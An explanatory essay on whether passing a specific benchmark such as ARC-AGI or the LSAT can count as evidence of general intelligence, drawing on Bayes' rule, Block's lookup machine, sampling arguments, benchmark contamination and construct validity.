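# Can passing a specific test be evidence of general intelligence?

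## What are the two objections, and what do their terms mean?

General intelligence is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, a wide and open-ended range of problems. A machine with this ability is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most people who use the term mean a machine at or above the human level. Nobody can observe the ability directly, so AI researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. When a system does well on a hard benchmark, people usually dispute whether the score is evidence of general intelligence.

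One such dispute began around the end of 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model o3 had far outscored earlier systems on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI. Some researchers saw a breakthrough towards AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed, saying, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." A similar dispute followed in September 2026, over a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and a newer version of the benchmark. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, responded within hours. In *Hot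 take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but was no proof of AGI, despite the test's name.

Two tests will come up often. The LSAT (Law School Admission Test) is a standardised, mostly multiple-choice exam that American law schools use to select applicants. Its questions require close reading and logical reasoning, but no knowledge of law. The AI researcher François Chollet published the other test, ARC-AGI, in 2019. It shows the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the test-taker must then apply to a new grid. Its third version replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

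### Three senses of "general intelligence"

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that definitions of AGI differ in at least two ways. Some require that a system can already do the tasks, and others that it can learn them. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. These differences already allow eight definitions of AGI. The difference between doing and learning matters most for what a test can show, and psychology has another sense of general intelligence that fits neither.

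The plainest sense of "general intelligence" is breadth of competence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) suggest defining it as the extent to which a system can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, also emphasizes performance, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Breadth comes in degrees, since no finite system succeeds everywhere. It is also hard to measure with a single score because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh all the possible goals and environments. A judge who cares about chess and a judge who cares about cooking could rank the same two machines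 in opposite orders.

In another sense, intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what it had built in), its experience (how much practice it needed) and the difficulty of generalising (how much the new tasks differ from the old ones). Suppose that two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. On Chollet's account, the quick learner is far more intelligent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his benchmark, defines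 AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The third sense comes from testing people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on seemingly unrelated mental tests were correlated. He proposed a common factor behind them, which psychologists call *g* or "general intelligence". The factor summarises differences among many test-takers. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but does not explain how cars move. A single machine has no *g* in this sense until someone chooses a population and compares the machine with it.

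A pocket calculator shows how the three senses differ. As the data scientist Roitblat (2025) observes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, it can solve a nearly infinite number of problems. But they are all arithmetic, so the number of problems solved doesn't measure breadth. If the manufacturer kept adding functions, such as unit conversion, tax rules, chess openings and a bank of solved law exams, the calculator's competence would broaden with every release, but its owner still couldn't teach it anything new. If a hundred ordinary calculators with chips of different speeds took timed tests in addition, long division and square roots, the faster ones would do better on every test. A statistician would then find a strong common factor, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

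Anyone who asks whether a test shows general intelligence therefore has three questions on their hands, and the answers may differ.

### The specificity objection

Recht's remark compresses an argument. Written out in full, it might go like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, a wide and open-ended range of problems.
2. A test contains a limited set of problems of a particular kind.
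3. A system can pass such a test by a test-specific method, meaning a method that gives it little or no ability outside the test.
4. Therefore, passing the test does not show that a system has general intelligence.

Roitblat opens with two premises: "general intelligence is general. Benchmarks are specific." He adds that a benchmark needs questions with known answers, while a critical property of general intelligence is the ability to innovate in unanticipated ways.

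Real cases support the premise about test-specific methods. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the programmers, not the program, pass the test, because they work out the abstract form of the problem themselves and write the solution into the code. Roitblat imagines a similar case for ARC-AGI, in which a developer generates all the grid patterns that fit the test's constraints, pays people to label the transformations, and has the model output those labels.

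Chollet explains why we rarely worry about this with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using a capacity that would also have let them learn many other things. A machine can play chess well without having such a general capacity.

People take the conclusion of the argument in three strengths, and a good deal depends on which one they mean.

The *contradiction version* is the strongest. In this version, a specific test of general intelligence is a contradiction in terms because "specific" is the opposite of "general", so no result could count as evidence, however the system got it. The premise about test-specific methods is not needed. Recht's words can be read this way, though he may only have meant that ARC-AGI is an odd set of puzzles. Chollet is suspicious of benchmarks, but his position rules this version out. He holds that no task demonstrates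 intelligence *unless* the task is itself one of acquiring skills across a broad range, which allows for a test of that kind.

The *insufficiency version* is that a system could pass the test and still lack general intelligence. Marcus wrote this about Astra, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, agrees. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that even a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It repeated the point in a post after Astra's result, noting that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The same post describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization", which is consistent with the warning. Chollet took a similar view of the first ARC-AGI in a remark that Willison (2025) reproduced. He thought a pass meant that a system had some fluid intelligence (the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems), but revealed rather little about how much.

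The *no-evidence version* holds that a pass should not change our opinion at all. Roitblat writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, because many other causes could have produced the same answers, just as missing cookies do not reveal who emptied the jar. Elsewhere in the same paper, he claims only that ARC-AGI gives no "definitive evidence" of progress, which is the insufficiency version and is easy to confuse with the no-evidence version.

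The distinction matters because someone who calls a test result a step towards AGI may mean that it proves the machine has general intelligence, or only that it is some evidence for this. Objecting that the result isn't proof rebuts only the first claim. To reject both, the critic needs the contradiction version or the no-evidence version of the objection.

### The undefinability objection

A few days after Astra's launch Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He offered no definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and Marcus complained that such announcements muddy the debate when nobody has first settled what the term means. Turned into a general argument about tests, the complaint becomes the *no-agreement version* of the undefinability objection:

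1. A test can measure a property only if there is an agreed account of what the property is.
2. There is no agreed account of general intelligence.
3. Therefore, no test can be a test of general intelligence.

Researchers disagree about how to define intelligence and AGI. Chollet cites a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat divergent definitions of intelligence, and a 2007 review in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70. Goldfeder and colleagues rejected all the leading definitions of AGI, some as impossible to achieve, some as not really general, and one as impossible to assess. One of the rejected definitions came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote *A Definition of AGI* because the field lacked a concrete one.

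Some critics go further and doubt that the term has a coherent meaning. Pinker finds most descriptions of AGI either circular ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained) or mystical (a power to solve any problem). The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, has said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that humans only seem general to themselves, and that they are terrible at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with *universal* intelligence (The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis considers a brain general because its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have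 finite time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis himself grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as "general".

The *escape version* of the objection is more radical, and people imply it more often than they state it:

1. A test needs an explicit description, fixed in advance, of what counts as success.
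2. General intelligence is whatever escapes every such description.
3. Therefore, anything that a test describes is, for that very reason, not general intelligence.

Roitblat comes close to the middle premise when he writes that no explicit set of moves can describe general intelligence, because a general intelligence has to create its own moves. His claim is about the ability itself, but one can also reach the premise from how people talk about intelligence. Critics have tended to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a habit known as the AI effect.

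If researchers ever settled on a definition, the no-agreement version would no longer apply. Defenders of the escape version could still maintain it by replying that the experts had evidently agreed on something else.

### How the objections pull against each other

Critics often make both objections at once, though the two are hard to combine. The specificity objection depends on "general intelligence" having a definite meaning, because judging that a method gives "little or no ability outside the test" requires knowing which outside abilities would count. If the term has no definite meaning, nobody can complain that passing the LSAT falls short of it. According to Expansión, Marcus made both objections in response to Huang. He objected that Huang had not established what AGI means, but he also maintained that Astra falls below the conventional definitions of AGI, which assumes that such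 definitions exist.

A critic can keep both objections by offering them as alternatives. Either "general intelligence" has a definite meaning and a specific test does not capture it, or it has none and there is nothing to test for. The critic can also keep both by claiming only that general intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, is wider than a set of grid puzzles. That claim is compatible with the no-agreement version, because people who disagree about a definition can still agree on a minimum. It fits poorly with the escape version, on which general intelligence would escape even that minimal description.

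## Does the word "general" rule out every specific test?

The word "general" doesn't rule out every specific test in advance, so the contradiction version of the specificity objection fails. We still have to look at the machine and how it got its score. "General" describes an ability and "specific" describes a test, and the two would contradict each other only if a test had to share the properties of whatever it measures, which it doesn't. A cook tastes one spoonful to find out whether the whole pot needs salt, and a pollster interviews a thousand people to learn about millions. Either sample can mislead, for instance if the salt has sunk to the bottom, but one bad sample doesn't show that sampling itself is unsound.

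Roitblat's premises, that general intelligence is general and that benchmarks are specific, sound like the contradiction version of the argument. But he concludes only that no set of benchmarks can be "sufficient to demonstrate" generality. He also wants researchers to design careful experiments to test whether a competence is general. These experiments would consist of particular tasks with particular results, so he can hardly think that specific evidence never bears on a general ability.

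### Inferring the method from the answer

Roitblat's main argument is about causes. A benchmark shows whether a system produces correct answers, but he wants to know whether it uses general intelligence to produce them. People who move from the first to the second reason like this:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. The system passes the test.
3. Therefore, the system has general intelligence.

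Logicians call this affirming the consequent. It is invalid, because something other than general intelligence may have produced the pass.

Under the scheme for solving ARC-AGI with human-labelled grid patterns, the finished model would do no reasoning of its own. Roitblat thinks a model with billions of parameters could handle the number of patterns, since the puzzles draw on a small stock of ideas that come naturally to people, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goal-directed movement. This is less obvious than he suggests, because a full-size grid has 900 cells and ten possible colours for each, which allows 10^900 colourings. The scheme would work only if limiting the puzzles to those ideas ruled out nearly all of them. But even if nobody could carry it out, the scheme would still show that passing the test does not logically guarantee reasoning.

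A milder case has already occurred with Bongard problems, which show two groups of six drawings. The solver has to say what the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. Roitblat recounts that in 2018 a researcher named Kharagorgiev replaced this open question with a choice, in which his system saw five drawings from each group and only had to decide which of two other drawings matched the first group. He also trained the system on a million images built from 24 basic shapes. It did passably, but Kharagorgiev had done most of the abstraction himself.

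The argument therefore supports the insufficiency version of the objection, that a pass doesn't prove general intelligence, but not the no-evidence version, that a pass is no evidence of it. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles also reasons from an effect to one of its possible causes, and her reasoning is sound if she concludes only that the patient probably has measles. Likewise, Roitblat's missing cookies give us more reason to suspect whoever was in the kitchen.

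A tester who can vary the problem and time the answers can sometimes learn something about the method, too. One of Roitblat's own examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. One program might try every arrangement and report that none works. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners were the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of each. Both programs answer "no", and a tester couldn't tell them apart from that answer alone. On larger boards, however, the first program's search soon becomes hopeless, while the second still answers at once.

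### A machine with every reply in store

Roitblat also appeals to a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies.

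The example shows that a machine could have a complete capacity for sensible conversation and still lack intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the replies are produced. Block considers the objection that an hour of talk would require about 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

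Block accepts that we normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, and claims only that this can mislead us. In another of his examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His games are no evidence of his skill, but anyone could find that out by making him play one grandmaster alone.

Block's lookup machine does little to support the specificity objection. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, and his complaint is that the machine has none, not that it is narrow. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, so it would do rather well by the standard of broad competence. A better example for the objection is a stored answer key for one exam, which also takes up almost no space, whereas Block's tape would not fit in the universe.

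### How far a sample reaches

The philosopher James Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, did not demand proof of intelligence. As Shieber (2007) recounts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Moor regarded a pass as good inductive evidence of intelligence, which later evidence could overturn. A critic named Stalker answered that a pass was better explained by the machine following a particular computational procedure. Moor replied that intelligence explained the pass at least as well. Every program follows some procedure, as would a generally intelligent one, so Stalker's explanation competes with general intelligence only if the procedure works on the test and on little else.

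We rely on finite evidence about people too. Shieber imagines an hour's conversation in perfect Italian with a man called Pietro. Afterwards, a friend insists that Pietro isn't fluent and is faking it to win a scholarship. The friend's claim sounds silly, even though an hour covers only a tiny part of what one can say in Italian. If a limited performance could never support a claim about an open-ended ability, nobody could know that anyone speaks Italian or that any human has general intelligence.

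This reply defeats the contradiction version, and also the no-evidence version if that rests only on tests being finite. But the critic can point out that we know different things about people and machines before we test them. Roitblat notes that when we test people, we assume they have human intelligence and ask how much, whereas with a machine we are asking whether it has any. He also cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a score on the SAT, an American college admission test, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than a person could memorise in that time. So a machine's score needs more support than a person's before we draw the same conclusion from it.

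Shieber tries to quantify how much a sample can establish. Suppose someone throws darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size, and three-quarters land in the red. After four darts, the patch could easily cover less than half of the board, but after a hundred this is very unlikely. Now let each dart stand for a problem, and the red patch for the problems a system can solve. If the system can solve no more than half of all the problems, the probability that it solves over three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred problems and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. This bound does not depend on the total number of problems, so it holds however wide their range is.

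The same reasoning limits what a lookup machine can do. To have a sensible reply ready in a fixed fraction of all possible conversations, it needs a memory that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits, and he takes English to carry about five bits per word. A lookup machine that used all of this capacity would run out after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Shieber concedes Block's logical point and claims only that the lookup machine is no practical reason to doubt that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence. His argument also requires that the judge be free to ask anything. If she keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared for, the transcript can look impressive without being evidence of intelligence.

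Shieber's formula depends on the tester drawing problems at random, uniformly and independently, from the whole range, and benchmark designers rarely do this. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* story that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their two main cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. They find that the tasks in such benchmarks are mostly "samples of convenience", built from whatever the developers could easily get, where one would expect tasks chosen systematically or based on a theory of the ability.

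Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and discuss claims to general vision or general language understanding. They argue that no benchmark defined by a dataset can adequately capture such a general-purpose ability. But they allow that a benchmark like GLUE could in principle test one kind of generalisation, in which knowledge of a language acquired on one task carries over to others. Their criticism of how developers choose tasks applies even more strongly to claims about AGI. A system's results on a hundred randomly chosen ARC-AGI puzzles are good evidence of how it would do on other ARC-AGI puzzles. But the puzzles are not a random sample of all problems, and adding more tests would widen the sample without making it random. To infer general intelligence from success at the puzzles, we need some further reason to think that systems that do well on them also tend to do well on other problems.

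### Tests that a general intelligence could not fail

Failing a specific test might also rule out general intelligence, even if passing one could not establish it. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements that any system with human-level general intelligence would have to meet, with a test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals whose meaning it does not know, and has to learn to predict the next one. According to Šprogar, a single failure shows that the system lacks general intelligence. Passing all twelve tests is not enough to establish general intelligence, because the tests are public and an engineer could design a system specifically to pass them.

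If every general intelligence passes the test and this system fails, then it is not a general intelligence. That inference is deductively valid, unlike the inference from a pass. One such test would refute the contradiction version, on which no specific result could count either way. It would not refute the insufficiency version, which Šprogar accepts. The no-evidence version now seems strange, since a failure would count against general intelligence while a pass would not count in its favor, but showing what is wrong with that requires probability rather than deduction.

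Passing a specific test is rarely strictly necessary for general intelligence. A brilliant person who cannot read English would fail the LSAT, and one who could not see the grids would fail ARC-AGI. One of Šprogar's requirements is determinism, meaning that the same input must always take the system from a given state to the same next state. But a system with some randomness might still be generally intelligent.

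Necessary conditions are also easy to confuse with sufficient ones. Šprogar writes that a demonstrably unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would falsify the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is only that the requirements are necessary, and such a system would show only that they are not sufficient. Falsifying the hypothesis would take a general intelligence that does not meet at least one of them.

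### General over which tasks?

Random sampling requires a population to sample from, and most claims about AGI do not name one. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such claims have no definite meaning without one. In this framework, a system counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires the system to reach a set level of performance on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

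Majumdar's central proof considers a system that does better at some tasks than at others. One distribution can contain only a task the system does well, and another only a task it does badly. If the required level lies between its scores on those two tasks, the system meets the standard under the first distribution and misses it under the second, so whether it is AGI can't be settled without specifying the distribution. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite family of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, because some distribution puts all the weight there. Claiming a high average "whatever the distribution" therefore means claiming that the system does well at every task. Humans would not meet that standard, as they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic.

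How much this proves depends on the definition. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a distribution of tasks, so it is not very surprising that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the distribution. A definition that required a minimum score on every task would avoid this dependence. Majumdar grants that such a definition is well formed but rejects it because adding one impossible task would disqualify every system. Nobody would call a system general for doing well on a distribution of one task, though, and if we considered only broad distributions, verdicts about which systems are general might differ much less.

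Two further theorems seem to threaten tests more directly, but their proofs establish less than Majumdar claims. One concerns small changes in the distribution. If a system fails at any task, shifting enough weight onto that task will make the system violate the breadth axiom. Majumdar says an arbitrarily small shift is enough, but the proof works only for shifts larger than δ. If the definition tolerates 5% failures, the proof requires shifting more than 5% of the weight.

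According to the other theorem, no finite record of performance can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution, and in the worst case any rule for deciding does no better than a coin toss. To prove this, Majumdar takes a distribution on which the system does well enough and mixes in enough of a task it fails to push its failures above the tolerated share. If the system never fails on the original distribution, a long enough test will usually reveal the difference between the two. If it fails one task in ten on the new distribution, for instance, fifty random tasks will include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. Still, no finite sample can reliably distinguish a system that fails exactly the tolerated share of tasks from one that fails very slightly more.

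These results undermine vague claims more than they undermine tests. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is at least a rough description of a distribution, and a tester could draw tasks from it. Majumdar includes a standard theorem from learning theory that shows when this works. Suppose a system has adapted to *n* randomly drawn tasks. On average, the difference between its score on those tasks and its expected score on the whole distribution is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information about those particular tasks the system has retained. With many tasks and little retained information, the two scores must be close. If the system has memorised the tasks, *I* is large, and a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee a good score on the whole distribution.

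## When does a test score raise the probability of general intelligence?

A test score raises the probability that a system has general intelligence if generally intelligent systems are more likely than other systems to get that score. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely they are, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule also implies that if failing a test would lower the probability of general intelligence, passing it must raise that probability.

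### Bayes' rule with numbers

Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, in whichever sense we have chosen, and ¬G the hypothesis that it lacks it. P(G) is the probability we give to G before the test, and P(G | pass) is the probability we should give to it once we know that the system passed. P(pass | G) is the chance that a system with general intelligence would pass, and P(pass | ¬G) is the chance that a system without it would. The rule is then:

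P(G | pass) / P(¬G | pass) = P(G) / P(¬G) × P(pass | G) / P(pass | ¬G)

The left-hand side is the odds on general intelligence after the pass. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the pass, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* also calls the Bayes factor. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). For a failure, we replace the two pass rates with the failure rates.

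Suppose, for illustration, that we are 10% confident that a system has general intelligence, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a general system has a 90% chance of passing the test. If 60% of non-general systems also pass, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. A pass changes the odds to 1.5 to 9, and the probability rises only to about 14%. If just 5% of non-general systems pass, the ratio is 18, the odds become 18 to 9, and the probability rises to about 67%.

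A pass is evidence of general intelligence if systems with it pass more often than systems without it, which makes the likelihood ratio greater than 1, though the evidence may be very weak. A pass would be proof only if no system without general intelligence could pass, so that P(pass | ¬G) was zero. Roitblat's point that other causes could have produced the right answers shows only that this probability is above zero. The no-evidence version of the specificity objection is correct only if systems with and without general intelligence pass equally often.

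Under the rule, two people can also agree about a test and still disagree about whether the machine has general intelligence, because they differed on how plausible that was before the test. With a likelihood ratio of 18, a sceptic who started at 1% ends up at about 15%, and an enthusiast who started at 50% ends up at about 95%.

The hardest number to estimate is usually P(pass | ¬G), because it depends on which non-general systems we count. The useful comparison is with those that the machine being tested might actually be, such as a language model that has read many law exams and can do little else. If we also counted every pocket calculator, almost no non-general system would pass the LSAT, and any pass would look decisive, even though we already knew the machine wasn't a calculator.

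### What a failure shows

The table adds a third imaginary test to the two above, an extremely hard problem that most general systems would fail and almost no non-general system could solve. The starting probability is 10% for all three tests.

| Test | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability of G after a pass | Probability of G after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to game | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
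| Hard to game | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Extremely hard | 30% | 0.1% | 97% | 7% |

On the test that is easy to game, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. General systems fail it 10% of the time and other systems 40%, so a failure divides the odds of general intelligence by 4, while a pass multiplies them by 1.5. On the extremely hard test, a pass multiplies the odds by 300, but a failure hardly changes them because nearly every system fails. A failure is therefore most informative when general systems almost never fail, and a pass when non-general systems almost never pass.

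A general system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its intelligence, as a brilliant person who cannot read English would. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that evidence usually bears on a hypothesis only given auxiliary assumptions, such as how a disease affects the results of a blood test. When we treat a machine's failure on the LSAT as evidence against general intelligence, we assume that it could read the questions and that the scoring software could read its answers. If we doubt either assumption, we should expect general systems to fail more often, so the failure is weaker evidence.

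If failing a test lowers the probability that a system is generally intelligent, passing it must raise that probability, as long as both results are possible. This is because the starting probability must equal the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. On the test that is easy to game, 63% of all systems pass (9% are general systems that pass, and 54% are other systems that pass). The probability is 14.3% after a pass and 2.7% after a failure, and weighting these by 63% and 37% gives the starting probability of 10%. The increase may be tiny, but a critic who holds that failing ARC-AGI shows a lack of general intelligence has to accept that passing it is at least slight evidence of general intelligence.

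### How a score loses its weight

Several things let a system without general intelligence pass:

- Contamination puts the test's questions, or close copies of them, into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who received the exam questions in advance.
- Training on similar items helps even if the model never sees the real questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends generating fresh questions, but grants that a model may still be familiar with the kind of question the generator produces.
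- Engineers can build a system for the test, as Evans did with ANALOGY. They can also do this without meaning to. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, explain, researchers competing on a popular benchmark keep whichever techniques raise its score, so their methods gradually come to fit it.
- The questions may contain shortcuts. MNLI, a widely used language benchmark, presents two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, partly because people who write contradictions tend to use words like "not".

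Each of these raises P(pass | ¬G), which limits how much evidence a pass can provide. Since at most 100% of general systems can pass, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/P(pass | ¬G). The limit is 20 if 5% of non-general systems pass, and about 1.7 if 60% pass. Suppose 5% of non-general systems pass a test when it is new and obscure, and 60% pass the same questions a few years later, when the test is famous and companies advertise their scores on it. If 90% of general systems pass in both cases, a pass raises the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 67% when the test is new, but only from 10% to 14% later.

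This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to benchmarks. A benchmark is valid only while scores on it correlate with the underlying ability. Training on its items and selective reporting both weaken that correlation. Selective reporting alone can make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose a non-general system has a 5% chance of passing each of twenty unrelated tests. It then has a 64% chance of passing at least one. If its developer announces only the pass, a reader who knows only that the system passed something should raise the probability that it is general from 10% to about 15%, not to 67%.

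Optimising for a test does not always stop it from measuring the ability, though. High jumpers train for years to clear a bar, and the bar still measures how high they can jump, because nobody has found another way over it. With a benchmark, it is often unclear whether optimisation has produced the ability or a way to score well without it. If a developer finished a system before the test existed, nobody can have built the system for that test, and later attempts to game the test do not weaken that system's result.

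### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot observe a person's reasoning ability directly either. They assess a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, usually by asking several narrower questions.

A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

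A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property. If two groups of researchers independently write tests of legal reasoning, systems that do well on one should do well on the other. A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not correlate with unrelated abilities. A reasoning test that requires answers in a strict computer-readable format may partly measure formatting ability. A test has criterion validity if its scores match something outside the test that we already trust as a sign of the property. High scorers on a programming test should write code that works in real projects.

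Poor content validity mostly raises P(pass | ¬G), because a system can pass with only the part of the ability that the test covers. A strict answer format can lower P(pass | G) by causing able systems to fail, which makes a failure less informative.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what construct validity requires. The psychologist Denny Borsboom gives a causal account, in which a test is valid only if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. Roitblat requires something similar when he asks whether general intelligence produced the answers. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because nobody has found internal mechanisms that correspond to something as broad as reasoning. He prefers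 an older account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a property gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other properties and to observable results. To validate a reasoning test this way, researchers would first state how reasoning should relate to, say, working memory and sequence puzzles, and then check whether the scores fit.

On that account, we can learn little from a single score until we know how it relates to other scores. Freiesleben suggests starting from the networks psychologists have already worked out for people, but admits that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in language models than in people. If it does, a test valid for people may not be valid for language models, even if the questions are identical.

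### What the 2025 review found

Bean and colleagues examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

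Nearly all of these papers had at least one weakness. While 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference from luck. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get.

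The review covers what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. Its sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A single reviewer read most of the papers, and when a second reviewer read 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. Still, most of these benchmarks are meant to measure something narrower than general intelligence, such as writing code. If designers often fail to show that a test measures coding ability, we should expect more evidence from them before we accept a test of general intelligence.

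For example, the reviewers assessed GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They considered it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination had probably inflated scores over time. They were less satisfied with its use as a test of general logical reasoning, and a claim of general intelligence is far broader than that.

### Changing the questions

Researchers can sometimes find out how a model got its score by altering the questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic. If a small edit changes the correct answer, a model that memorised the original will tend to repeat the old answer, while one that works the problem out will change its answer. If the edit only rephrases the question, the reasoning model should still succeed, but the memorising model may fail. Researchers can also write new questions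 of about the same difficulty and see whether the score drops.

In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared rare *xiehouyu*, Chinese riddles that often rely on a pun, with 243 new ones written by linguistics students. The rare riddles came from a dictionary. One riddle begins "Confucius moves house". The literal answer is that he has nothing but books, and since "book" and "lose" sound alike in Chinese, the intended answer is "nothing but losing". Each riddle came with four possible answers. Native speakers got 71.5% of the rare riddles right and 68.6% of the new ones, so the new riddles were not much harder.

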